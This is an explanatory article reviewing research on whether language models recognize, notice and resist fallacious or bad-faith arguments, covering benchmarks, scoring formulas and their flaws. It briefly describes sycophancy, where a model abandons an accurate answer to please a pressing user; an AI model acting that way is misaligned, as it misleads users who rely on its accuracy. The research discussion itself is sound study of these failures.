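# Can Language Models Recognize and Resist Bad-Faith Argument?

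## What is bad-faith argument, and what would it mean for a model to recognize or resist it?

Bad-faith argument means arguing to win, or to protect a conclusion, while pretending to seek the truth or to answer the other side. Someone who argues this way may misstate an opponent's position, change the standard of proof once the opponent has met it, or reason backwards from the conclusion they wanted. The study of such tricks goes back at least to Aristotle, whose *On Sophistical Refutations* describes arguments that only look like refutations. Language models give this study a new practical use, because people now argue with them, ask them to judge other people's arguments, and have them write arguments.

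A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, where it repeatedly predicts the next word and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the prediction. That alone produces fluent text but not a helpful assistant, so people then rate or rank the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high score. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), which presents a collection of texts for testing whether models can find flawed arguments, describes OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as a product of this method. For Zephyr, a small open model in the same tests, GPT-4 rather than people evaluated the answers.

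Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A model trained on human ratings can pick it up because people often rate an answer more highly when it agrees with what they already think. This matters here because a user who presses a bad argument is also signalling which answer would please them.

### Straw man, goalpost-shifting and motivated reasoning

A straw man replaces an opponent's claim with a weaker or more extreme one and attacks that. For example, Anna says the town should lower the speed limit outside the school, and Ben replies that banning cars would ruin the shops.

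Helwe and colleagues give a schema for the straw man. One speaker claims P. A second speaker distorts the claim into P′, attacks P′, and concludes not-P. In the example, P is the lower speed limit and P′ is the ban on cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses its own example to point out two errors in this reasoning. The first speaker does not hold P′, and even if she did, refuting P′ would not refute P.

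Whether a reply is a straw man depends on what the first speaker said as well as on the reply itself. In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton gives the example of Bob, who has defended moderate environmental laws, and Arlene, who accuses him of wanting to eliminate private property and industrial manufacturing. If Bob had called for that, the same words from Arlene could be fair criticism. Walton defines a person's position as their commitments, which are the statements they have asserted or conceded in the dialogue and can be held to until they openly withdraw them. He also warns against finding straw men everywhere, since a misquotation counts as one only if the speaker uses it to refute or criticize the person misquoted.

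Goalpost-shifting is changing the claim or the standard of proof, without saying so, after the original one has been met. Carl says he will trust the bridge if an engineer inspects it. When the engineer's report arrives, he says only ten years without an accident would convince him.

People can reasonably change their minds about what counts as good evidence, and Carl could have said that he set the bar too low and explained why. Instead, he drops his promise without saying so and carries on as if the engineer's report had failed the test. Shifting the goalposts like this is hard to fit into the usual catalogues of fallacies, because they mostly describe a single argument with premises and a conclusion, while finding a shifted goalpost requires comparing two statements made at different times. MAFALDA's list of more than twenty fallacies has no entry for it.

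Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. Dora, who loves coffee, hunts for mistakes in a study that reports harm from it. When an equally good study reports no harm, she accepts it after reading only the summary.

The standard account in psychology is that of Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of experiments on human subjects. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the beliefs and methods most likely to yield it. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, restate the contrast with a voter who either backs a policy because the party does or weighs the arguments for it. (Kunda calls both kinds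 of reasoning motivated. Most later writers, and most researchers who test models, keep the word for the directional kind.)

In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion (directional reasoners) try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often give up the conclusion if they can't. But their goal distorts their search for evidence. Someone who wants to believe in their own academic promise recalls more successes than failures. They don't notice that the search was lopsided, or that a search on another day might have justified the opposite conclusion, so their belief is sincere.

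Kunda also records an old objection to this line of research. A person's prior beliefs may be enough to make a self-serving conclusion seem more plausible, without any wish for it to be true. The objection has some force for language models too, since a model's leaning may reflect its training text rather than a goal.

### Fallacy and bad faith

A fallacy is a flawed pattern of argument that can persuade, whether or not the speaker knows it is flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's working definition is an argument that seems better than it really is. Helwe and colleagues use a stricter, logical definition, under which a fallacy is an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. This gives labellers a definite criterion, but it counts some sensible everyday reasoning as fallacious. For example, "The last ten buses were late, so this one probably will be" is sensible, even though its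 premise entails nothing about the next bus. The definition also leaves out circular arguments, because their premises do entail their conclusions, yet MAFALDA lists circular reasoning as a fallacy.

Whichever definition one prefers, a fallacy is a property of the argument, while bad faith is a property of the speaker's aim. Stevens, in *Sophisms and Contempt for Autonomy*, explains that an older vocabulary distinguished sophisms, which are fallacies used on purpose, from paralogisms, which are fallacies committed by mistake. According to Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, a sincere arguer believes the premises, the conclusion, and that the premises support the conclusion, whether or not the argument is good. So an honest person who misheard the speaker can commit a straw man, and a lobbyist who thinks a bill is harmless but is paid to help defeat it can argue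 against it with accurate figures and no logical errors.

Whether motivated reasoning counts as bad faith depends on the definition. Flowerree, in *When to Psychologize?*, counts a person as being in bad faith whenever the reason they give is not the one that motivates them and they would deny the real one, even if they have deceived themselves. Dora may well meet that definition, but she does not meet the narrower one, which requires pretence.

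Readers can rarely tell from text alone whether a writer is arguing in bad faith or has made an honest mistake. A message that begins "So you're saying" and then misstates the answer may come from a troll or from someone who read too quickly. Stevens reports that much of argumentation theory accepts a rule that whoever evaluates an argument need not speculate about the arguer's inner states. Stevens thinks this is a mistake, because a sophism shows a disrespect for the listener that an honest error does not. That is a good reason to care about intent, but it doesn't make intent easier to detect. Propaganda research has the same problem. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition of propaganda that depends on deliberate design, but its annotators marked the techniques used in news articles, not the intent behind them.

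Misrepresentation is easier to establish than motive. For Walton, a person's commitments depend on what they said rather than on their state of mind, so they can be established by checking the record. When the record allows several readings, he gives the absent speaker the benefit of the doubt. A conversation with a language model normally leaves a complete transcript, so it is often possible to determine whether someone's earlier statements were misrepresented.

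Motive can sometimes be detected, usually by comparing several cases. Flowerree imagines an employer, Jim, who turns down Kimi because she is aggressive and loud and then favours Chad because he is aggressive and loud. Each decision looks unremarkable alone, but together they show that the reason Jim gives cannot be his whole reason.

Flowerree argues that disbelieving a sincere person's account of their own reasons insults them and shuts them out of the discussion, because nobody weighs a reason they have already dismissed as a cover for something else. If the imputed motive is ugly, the person also suffers undeserved censure. Pretending to agree while privately discounting what they say is condescending too. Flowerree concludes that one should dismiss a sincere speaker's reasons only when in a position to know that they are in bad faith. The argument concerns relations between people, but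 when a model wrongly accuses a user, the user is insulted and unheard in much the same way. If the user had only misread the model's answer, they also miss the correction they needed.

If people are too reluctant to point out bad faith, it can go unnoticed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *assume bad faith* describes a conversation in which Alice raises one distraction after another and Bob patiently answers each, while the others never see the pattern. According to the commenter, the post itself objects to treating accusations of bad faith as taboo. A model can fairly easily describe the pattern from the transcript ("you asked for one study, and now you are asking for something else") without commenting on the user's motive, and this does no harm if the user is sincere.

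### Four abilities

Suppose a user asks a model whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the model answers that studies have not found that it does. "So you're saying nothing people do to their joints can hurt them," the user writes. The model replies that it meant only knuckle-cracking. "Show me one study that compared people who crack their knuckles with people who don't, and I'll drop it," the user writes. The model describes such a study, in which X-rays showed about as much arthritis in both groups. "One study proves nothing," the user answers. "Until somebody follows people from birth to death, you have to admit that it causes arthritis."

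The footballer remark is a straw man. In the last message, the user moves the goalposts after promising to drop the matter if shown one study, and also treats missing proof of safety as proof of harm. A lifelong study would be better evidence, and a user who asked for one at the start would have been demanding but not unfair.

Researchers test four abilities that bear on an exchange like this one.

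| Ability | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a fallacy when asked (fallacy detection; naming the type is fallacy classification) | Given the transcript and asked to look for fallacies, the model picks out the footballer remark and calls it a straw man | It finds nothing, gives the wrong name, or also flags the user's innocent opening question |
| Noticing a fallacy unasked (fallacy awareness) | In mid-conversation, the model points out that it spoke only of knuckles, and later that the user had asked for one study | It starts discussing football injuries, or goes looking for a lifelong study as if the user had wanted one all along |
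| Holding a correct position (resistance) | The model keeps its answer and grants that a lifelong study would tell us more | It apologizes and says that knuckle-cracking probably does cause arthritis |
| Not committing the fallacy | The model restates the user's doubts as the user put them | It replies that the user rejects all medical research |

Success at one of these abilities is weak evidence of success at another. Studies of people give some reason for caution. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reviews research on "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened doses of manipulation together with rebuttals. Inoculation has been shown to work best at helping people recognize the techniques. Recognition correlates with resistance but does not automatically lead to it, and people who can spot manipulation in a controlled experiment do not always spot it unprompted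 in daily life.

A model can also have one of these abilities and lack another. A sycophantic model might label the footballer remark correctly in a test but still give way when a user makes it. A stubborn model would score well on resistance while ignoring good arguments as well as bad ones, so a fair test of resistance needs some cases where the user is right. The fourth ability raises the question of aim again. It is disputed whether a language model has aims in the sense that a lobbyist does. Most tests avoid the question by recording only whether the model's writing shows that it distorted a position, or judged the same evidence differently depending on which side it favoured.

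### Precision, recall and F1

Tests of detection usually report three numbers. Precision is the share of the items a model flagged that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of the deserving items that the model managed to flag. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model must do well on both to get a high F1.

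Suppose that 1,000 users misstate a model's answer, 50 of them on purpose. The model accuses 40 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 honest users, or one in ten. Its recall is 0.8, but its precision is only 40 out of 135, or about 0.3, so roughly seven in ten accusations are false. When most users are honest, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. The model's F1 is about 0.43. Accusing everybody would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 0.05, for an F1 below 0.1.

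Fallacies in running text are hard to score because two careful readers may disagree about where a fallacy begins and what to call it. In their benchmark, MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues therefore let a passage carry several acceptable labels, any one of which counts as correct. They also give partial credit for overlap. If three tenths of a flagged passage falls inside a correctly labelled one, it earns 0.3 towards precision. Where the labellers accepted "no fallacy" as a possible reading, a model that flags nothing loses no recall. This scoring is more lenient about labels than a test with a single right answer per passage, so F1 scores from the two are not directly comparable.

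## How well do models identify fallacies when asked to?

Argument mining is the branch of language processing that finds arguments in text and identifies which sentence is the claim, which sentences support it, and whether a reply attacks it. Researchers usually treat each of these as a labelling task, in which people label texts by hand and a program has to reproduce their labels on texts it hasn't seen. From about 2017, several groups applied this method to fallacies. One built a game, Argotario, to collect fallacious arguments from its players, and others labelled personal attacks on a Reddit debating forum or propaganda techniques in the news.

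This makes fallacy detection easy to score. But a score measures only how often a program's answers match one set of labels, so it matters where the labels came from.

### Building the datasets

In 2022, Jin and colleagues released LOGIC, a dataset of 2,449 short examples of fallacies sorted into 13 classes. Most of the examples come from teaching websites such as Quizizz and study.com. The straw man belongs to the class called "fallacy of extension". In one example, a teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who finished an unusually hard assignment, and the professor replies that perfect scores for everyone would stop students working.

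Some of the classes in LOGIC combine several fallacies. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) points out that the "intentional fallacy" class includes moving the goalposts along with several other moves, such as shifting the burden of proof. A good score on that class would therefore not show that a model can recognize moved goalposts. LOGIC also contains no sound arguments, so it can test whether a model names fallacies correctly but not whether it mistakes sound arguments for fallacious ones.

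For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) asked people to write fallacies instead of searching for existing ones. Each of 143 crowd workers read a news article and drafted a comment that either committed an assigned fallacy or argued without one. GPT-4 then suggested improvements, which the workers had to type in themselves because the interface blocked copying and pasting. The dataset has 7,706 comments on 648 articles, and 3,130 of the comments have no fallacy. The labels reflect what each writer intended, which is not always what a reader finds in the comment. CoCoLoFa covers eight types of fallacy, not including the straw man.

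For MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues discarded the existing labels on texts from LOGIC, Reddit and American political debates, and relabelled 200 of the texts from scratch. They discussed every fallacious passage, which took about 12 minutes per text and 130 person-hours in total. The new labels roughly matched the old ones for 71.5% of the texts. Much of the difference came from changes to the list of fallacies, but for more than a quarter of the texts, the answer counted as correct would still have been different a few years earlier.

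*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest collection so far, combining 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks. The datasets include LOGIC and a set of fallacies from televised US election debates. Both belong to a group called "argument reasoning", along with tasks such as identifying the unstated assumption behind a claim.

### Scores

The early results were poor. On MAFALDA, where a model has to find the fallacious passage and choose among more than twenty names for it, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.138 in 2023. Its F1 was 0.627 when scored only on whether it had found a fallacy, but random guessing scored 0.435 on that measure. On LOGIC, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 named the right class of fallacy 40% of the time.

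Papadopulos and colleagues more recently tested six models on LOGIC, with no help beyond the list of class names. Accuracy ranged from 55.8% for Llama 3.3 70B to 62.7% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All six models came out between May 2024 and April 2025, so these figures probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

In ArgBench, GPT-4.1 was the best of eleven models, with an average F1 of 0.56 on the argument reasoning group. Some fallacies are much easier to identify. When GPT-4.1 only had to say whether a text was an ad hominem (an attack on the person instead of the argument), its F1 was 0.867.

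Asking a model to think step by step did not help. When Ajjour and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-4.1's average on argument reasoning fell from 0.556 to 0.465. Errors across models included trouble with emotional language and failures to follow the instructions. Qwen3-32b left its reasoning unfinished in 78% of cases. Some of the drop therefore comes from unusable answers rather than bad judgement about arguments.

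### Two ways of improving the prompt

*Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) starts from the idea that a model needs to consider what an argument leaves unsaid. The paper illustrates its method with the sentence "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks."

1. GPT-3.5 writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal. Here the goal is to generalize about girls liking Starbucks.
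2. GPT-3.5 turns each of these into a question about the text. The goal leads to a question about what the text reveals of the speaker's attitude towards girls.
3. The model under test chooses a fallacy label three times, once with each question in front of it, and the researchers record its confidence each time.
4. The model receives the text again with all three questions and their ranking by confidence, and gives its final label.

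The confidence in the third step comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output. For a text x and a question Q,

conf(Q) = max over labels l of Σ log p(l | x, Q)

where the sum runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the label. The closer the result is to zero, the more confident the model.

With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 40% to 49% on LOGIC, from 18% to 78% on a set of climate news, and from 36% to 86% on texts about COVID-19. The COVID-19 test probably consisted of only fourteen texts, since the whole dataset has just 154 and the accuracies from single runs are all multiples of one fourteenth.

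The questions seem to matter more than the ranking. Without the ranking, GPT-4 still scored 48% on LOGIC, and on the COVID-19 texts it did better, at 93%. A ranking in random order sharply reduced accuracy on the climate texts, to 31%. Of the three kinds of question, those based on explanations helped most and those based on counterarguments helped least.

Some of the questions also assume that the argument contains a fallacy. One asks, "What is the flaw in the argument presented in this statement?" This wording may help a model name a flaw, but it is a bad way to find out whether the argument has one.

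Papadopulos and colleagues looked for wording patterns that could help models identify fallacies. Textbooks often give each fallacy a single logical form, but real examples vary more. So the researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B explain why each training example in LOGIC deserved its label. They then gave all the examples and explanations for each fallacy class to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), and had it extract recurring patterns, keeping the small connecting words and replacing the subject matter with placeholders. A typical pattern for the red herring, a change of subject, is "You asked about X, but I will tell you about Y."

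This gave roughly three to six patterns for each class. The researchers put the set that worked best on separate validation texts into the prompt. In another version, they also added the training example from each class that was most similar to the text being classified, along with that example's explanation. The table shows the percentage of LOGIC texts that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Class names only | With patterns | With patterns, examples and explanations |
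|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8 | 63.5 | 66.8 |

The patterns require labelled examples but no retraining of the model. They transfer to other datasets less well than the table might suggest. On the US election debates, o4-mini's accuracy was 65.5% with patterns from LOGIC and 67.3% with no patterns, while similar examples from the debates themselves raised it to 81.7%.

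Many of the remaining errors are near misses. When o4-mini was asked to list the five patterns that best fitted each text, its first choice belonged to the right class 66.7% of the time, and at least one of its five choices did 88.5% of the time.

### Scores for the straw man

Few researchers report separate scores for the straw man, and the available scores are discouraging. Jeong and colleagues had too few examples to judge how well models identify it. Papadopulos and colleagues found that models identified fallacies with a clear logical structure, such as circular reasoning, more easily than those that depend on context, such as the fallacy of extension, which includes the straw man. In one experiment, they asked each model for a two-sentence explanation along with its label, and the non-reasoning models averaged an F1 of only 0.13 on the fallacy of extension and 0.027 on the intentional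 fallacy, the class that includes moving the goalposts.

The exchange about extra points shows how models can misidentify a straw man. Papadopulos and colleagues asked four models to write out the argument's logical form before naming the fallacy. o4-mini wrote that the opponent attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal, and got the right answer. Llama and Gemma left out the exaggeration, so the form they wrote no longer described a straw man, and they called it a false cause and a deductive fallacy. GPT-4.1 mini noted that the professor had switched to perfect scores for everyone, but still chose hasty generalization.

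The method is little help in identifying moving the goalposts, because none of the five patterns the researchers give for the intentional fallacy describes a standard of proof that changes after someone has met it.

### False alarms

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts that a model flags as fallacious. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Socrates or Smartypants* using SmartyPat-Bench, a collection of 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters. They mixed these posts with 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages and asked nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, which contained a fallacy.

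The models missed almost no fallacies, but they also flagged many sound sentences as fallacious. In the published 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.845 and 0.934. If a model misses nothing and half the sentences are sound, F1 equals 2 / (2 + f), where f is the share of sound sentences it flags. The scores therefore imply that the models flagged very roughly 14% to 37% of the sound sentences.

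The posts are jokes and the sound sentences are not, so a model could tell many of them apart by tone alone. This makes the near-perfect recall less impressive and the false alarms more serious.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more prone to false alarms because they analyse too much. For instance, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking objected that it was too general to advise beginners to start with a flat board. The F1 scores only partly support this conclusion. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.934, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, scored about 0.85, and Claude 3.7 did slightly worse with extended thinking than without it. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored higher than GPT-4o.

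Reasoning models did better at naming the fallacies, and o3-mini did best. The scoring rule rewards right labels and penalizes wrong ones, with more weight on the labels a model lists first. All nine models scored below zero on the Reddit posts because their wrong labels outweighed their right ones. They were worst at contextomy, or quoting out of context, which they identified only 8% of the time on average. Contextomy is the closest fallacy in the collection to misrepresenting an opponent, but its examples are mostly jokes that take a saying too literally.

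Xu and colleagues suspect that models flag so many arguments as fallacious because they tend to treat a question about fallacies as a sign that there is one to find. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attributes this to surface cues, at least in smaller models trained on a single dataset. Words like "therefore" and "experts say" appear in many fallacious comments, so a model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of a fallacy.

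Singh trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on CoCoLoFa, and it reached an F1 of 86.2% on CoCoLoFa's test texts. Singh then tested it on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of which were sound. About 60% of the sound arguments contained suspicious phrases, which Singh had included on purpose. The model wrongly flagged 64% of the sound arguments as fallacious.

To correct this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments that look alike but differ in their logic. In one pair, a man hasn't eaten in 12 hours, and the conclusion is either "so he is probably hungry" or "so he must be a terrible guitar player". A model that relies on the word "so" to flag fallacies will get one of the two wrong. With these pairs added to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 26.7%, and recall rose from 84% to 95.3%. One weakness is that the guitar conclusion is absurd as well as unsupported, so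 a model could learn to spot absurdity instead of bad logic.

Larger models were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged 18.7% of the sound arguments as fallacious with a carefully written prompt, but 74% when Singh simply asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, yes or no. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54%. Singh takes this as a reason to prefer the small trained model, since users don't write careful prompts. But a company that builds a fallacy checker can write the prompt once for all its users, and with the careful prompt both Llama models raised fewer false alarms than the trained model.

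The trained model still tended to treat legitimate questions about a speaker's funding or conflicts of interest as ad hominem attacks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms matter more in real use than in these tests. In most of the tests, about half the texts are fallacious, but the proportion of fallacious messages on a real forum (the base rate) may be much lower.

Suppose that 5% of messages are fallacious, the same share as with the users who misstated a model's answer on purpose. Out of 2,000 messages, a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 95 of the 100 fallacious ones and 380 of the 1,900 sound ones. Only 95 of its 475 flags are right, or one in five. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

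precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

On a test where half the texts are fallacious, the same detector would have a precision of 83%. Better recall can't close the gap, since the detector already finds nearly every fallacy. At a base rate of 5%, half of its flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell to 5%. Nine in ten would be right only if it fell to about 0.6%, far below any rate Singh measured.

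Yeh and colleagues saw a similar drop in practice. On CoCoLoFa's test set, where 60% of the comments are fallacious, GPT-4o had a precision of 72%. They then had an expert label 500 real comments from the *New York Times*. GPT-4o still found 84% of the fallacies, but its precision fell to 21%.

That figure counts only CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types. The expert had noticed other fallacies too, and when Yeh and colleagues counted those, precision rose to 52%. So a large share of the apparent false alarms were comments in which the expert had also found a fallacy, just not one of the eight types.

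### When the labellers disagree

Experts often disagree with each other as well. Yeh and colleagues asked two linguists with doctorates to label 237 of the CoCoLoFa comments and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The linguists' average kappa was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed fairly well on slippery slopes (0.68) but little on hasty generalizations (0.21), and most of their disagreements were about whether a comment contained any fallacy. One comment said that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy means. Both linguists recognized an appeal to authority, but one of them thought it was valid.

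Many research teams have their labellers discuss the cases they disagree on until they settle on one answer. This makes agreement look better, but a model that gives a rejected answer is still marked wrong, even if that answer was reasonable.

The alternative labels and partial credit in MAFALDA's scoring are meant to avoid this. In a four-sentence example, the first two sentences say that a candidate won the last primary and will therefore win the next one, and the labellers accept either "false causality" or "causal oversimplification" for them. The fourth sentence is a straw man. A model flags the first sentence as false causality and the fourth as an ad hominem.

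The first flag scores 1 for precision and the second scores 0, so precision is 0.5. For recall, the score for each passage the labellers marked is the share of it that the model covered with an acceptable label. The model covered half of the first passage, if we measure length in sentences, and none of the second, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. If the labellers had chosen only causal oversimplification, the model would have scored zero.

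Even with this allowance, people do badly. Helwe and colleagues asked four other people to label 20 of the texts, and the four averaged an F1 of 0.186, only a little above GPT-3.5's 0.138 on all 200. When the researchers used one participant's labels as the answer key for the rest, the best average was 0.144. They take this as evidence that MAFALDA's labels are better than any one person's, but a key that accepts several answers is also easier to match. When scoring counted only whether a fallacy was present, the participants got 0.749, so much of the difficulty lay in marking the right sentences and choosing among more than twenty names. A model could likewise score low on the full task and still detect that an argument is flawed.

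## Do models notice a fallacy when nobody asks?

In the tests described so far, the questions indicated that there might be a fallacy. A user who argues badly gives no such warning, so the model has to notice the flaw while working out a reply. Awareness is also harder to measure than detection, because a model may recognize a bad argument without mentioning the flaw.

*Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put models into everyday conversations in which another character used a fallacy, and checked whether the models' replies showed any sign that they had noticed it. Five models showed awareness in 34.22% of the scenes on average. When asked directly whether there was a fallacy, they had an average F1 of 88.54%. Models probably do show less awareness of fallacies when nobody asks, but these two figures are a poor guide to how much less.

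### The scenes and the test

The ISFallacy dataset consists of short scenes in Chinese. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the drafts, with instructions to make each fallacy as subtle as possible. Three annotators then corrected them, discarding about 12% and substantially rewriting about a third of the rest. They also removed hints, such as a remark that a discussion had turned into a "tit-for-tat argument".

This left 1,260 scenes, 210 for each of six fallacies: appeal to emotion, faulty generalization, ad hominem, straw man, red herring and false dilemma (presenting two options as if there were no others). The researchers then varied the relationship between the characters (five settings) and the personality of the character the model plays (eight traits), giving 40 versions of each scene, or 50,400 in all.

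In one scene, a father says that his son Xiao Ming should spend at most an hour a day online, for his studies and health. Xiao Ming replies that his father makes it sound as if he only plays games and watches videos, when he often goes online for homework and classes. Xiao Ming's reply is the straw man, and the model has to answer as the father.

The test, called FATE, has two stages:

1. The model reads the scene and replies in character, however it likes.
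2. A simulated interviewer, introduced as a close friend, asks whether the model would do what the fallacy was meant to achieve (here, reconsider the limit) and then asks why.

GPT-4-Turbo judges the replies and is given the fallacy in each scene. It counts a reply as aware if the reply points out that something is wrong with the argument, names the fallacy, or explains the faulty reasoning. A reply doesn't need the technical term, and one passed by objecting that ten customers can't represent a whole market. On 1,200 sample replies, the judge agreed well with human assessors (kappa = 0.83).

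The fallacy awareness rate is

FAR = N_aware / (N_total − N_indeterminate)

where N_aware is the number of scenes in which the model showed awareness, N_total is the number of scenes, and N_indeterminate is the number in which nobody could tell, usually because the model's safety rules stopped it from answering. Suppose a model goes through 50 scenes, refuses to answer in 2 and shows awareness in 12. Its rate is 12 / (50 − 2), or 25%. If the model only asks for more details and still hasn't mentioned the flaw after three rounds, the scene counts as unaware.

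### Results by model

The table gives percentages. The last two columns come from a separate task in which the researchers asked the models directly whether a text contained a fallacy.

| Model | Aware in the free reply | Aware after both stages | Recall when asked | F1 when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.59 | 21.35 | 69.60 | 82.08 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 18.73 | 27.06 | 94.29 | 97.06 |
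| GLM-4 | 13.97 | 31.83 | 59.49 | 74.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.44 | 38.17 | 86.27 | 92.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.03 | 52.69 | 92.94 | 96.34 |
| Average | 21.95 | 34.22 | 80.52 | 88.54 |

DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the five models (January 2025) and the only reasoning model, did best. Niu and colleagues credit its reasoning training, because DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, reached only 37.0% after both stages. They may be right, but every scene contains a fallacy, so a model that had only become more inclined to find fault would also score higher. Some reasoning models do raise more false alarms.

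### How large is the gap?

The F1 scores have a problem. For each model, the paper lists the same number for precision and recall, such as 94.29% for GPT-4-Turbo. The harmonic mean of two equal numbers is that same number, so GPT-4-Turbo's F1 should also be 94.29%, yet the paper gives 97.06%. The published scores fit a different calculation. If precision is 1 and recall is r, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

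For GPT-4-Turbo, this gives 2 × 0.9429 / 1.9429 = 0.9706, and the same formula reproduces the other four scores. Precision is 1 when a model never flags a sound text as fallacious. Five models are unlikely to have all managed this, given that one of them missed four fallacies in ten. The test probably contained no sound texts, and Niu and colleagues describe none.

A program that answered "fallacy" every time would score 100% on such a test, so the average of 88.54% doesn't show whether the models can tell bad arguments from good ones.

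It would be fairer to compare awareness with recall, since both are shares of the fallacious scenes. That narrows the gap from 54 percentage points to 46. But recall also includes lucky answers. Suppose a model truly recognizes a share k of the fallacies, and says "fallacy" to the rest as often as it does to sound texts, at a rate f. Then r = k + (1 − k)f, so

k = (r − f) / (1 − f)

At the average recall of 0.805, k is about 0.76 if the false-alarm rate, f, is 20%. If f is 74%, as Singh measured for Llama 3.3 70B, k is only 0.25 and the gap disappears. Nobody knows the right value of f for these models and scenes.

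A third task gives better evidence for the gap. Niu and colleagues asked the models which of the six fallacies a text contained, and average recall was about 71%, compared with 17% for always giving the same answer. So the models could often identify the fallacy when asked which one was present, but mentioned it much less often in conversation. The comparison still favours classification, because the prompt for that task indicates that a fallacy is present and lists the six names.

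### Which fallacies and situations are hardest?

Niu and colleagues give a full breakdown for every model except DeepSeek-R1. Across the other four, awareness after both stages averaged 51% for false dilemmas, 33% for faulty generalizations, 29% for straw men, 25% for ad hominem attacks, 22% for red herrings and 18% for appeals to emotion. The paper's text lists red herrings among the fallacies that models notice most, but its figures rank them second from last. In the free replies alone, the models noticed only about 17% of the straw men and 2.5% of the appeals to emotion.

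Some of the dataset's appeals to emotion may not be fallacies. In one scene, Anna asks her friend Lynn for a rare album, says that she has been having a terrible time and that the music would mean a lot to her, and offers a set of art books in exchange. The scene is labelled a fallacy because Anna doesn't argue that the swap is of equal value. But a friend's unhappiness is a good reason to do her a favour, and a model that gives that answer hasn't missed a fallacy. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell expressing emotion from manipulating someone. They don't report how much the annotators agreed on the labels or how well people did on the same scenes.

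Awareness also varied with the social situation. It averaged 41% in scenes of conflict and 36% in competition, but 24% in cooperation and 20% in accommodation, where the characters are looking for a compromise. Niu and colleagues suggest that open confrontation makes models more alert. Confrontation also makes contradiction more acceptable, so a model might notice just as many fallacies in a friendly scene but mention fewer of them.

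The evidence that GPT-4-Turbo does poorly with family and friends is weaker than Niu and colleagues suggest, because they compare its results on 540 scenes with its score on all 1,260. On the same 540 scenes with no relationship specified, its awareness rate was 25.6%, almost the same as the 24.6% with friends. The rate was 22.4% with family, 28.9% with strangers, and 30.0% when the model played the character of higher rank.

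### Failing to notice, or being polite?

A father who notices that his son has twisted his words may let it pass and talk about homework, as most people would. If a model playing the father does the same, the test records it as unaware of the fallacy.

Niu and colleagues added the friend so that the model could speak frankly, and average awareness rose from 22% in the free replies to 34%. The models may therefore have kept quiet about some fallacies out of tact, although the friend's questions may also have made them think again. But the friend asks only what the model would do and why, not whether the argument was any good. If the father says he'll keep the limit because he worries about his son's health, he has answered the question well but still counts as unaware.

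The personality results suggest that the test measures willingness to object as well as noticing. When GPT-4-Turbo had to play a critical character, its awareness rate rose from 25.6% to 59.6%. As a submissive character it scored 8.9%, and as an insecure one 4.8%. An insecure character doesn't challenge people, so its low score may only mean that the model is playing the part well. The critical character's high score suggests that the model can recognize many fallacies it doesn't normally point out, though a critical character might object to sound arguments too.

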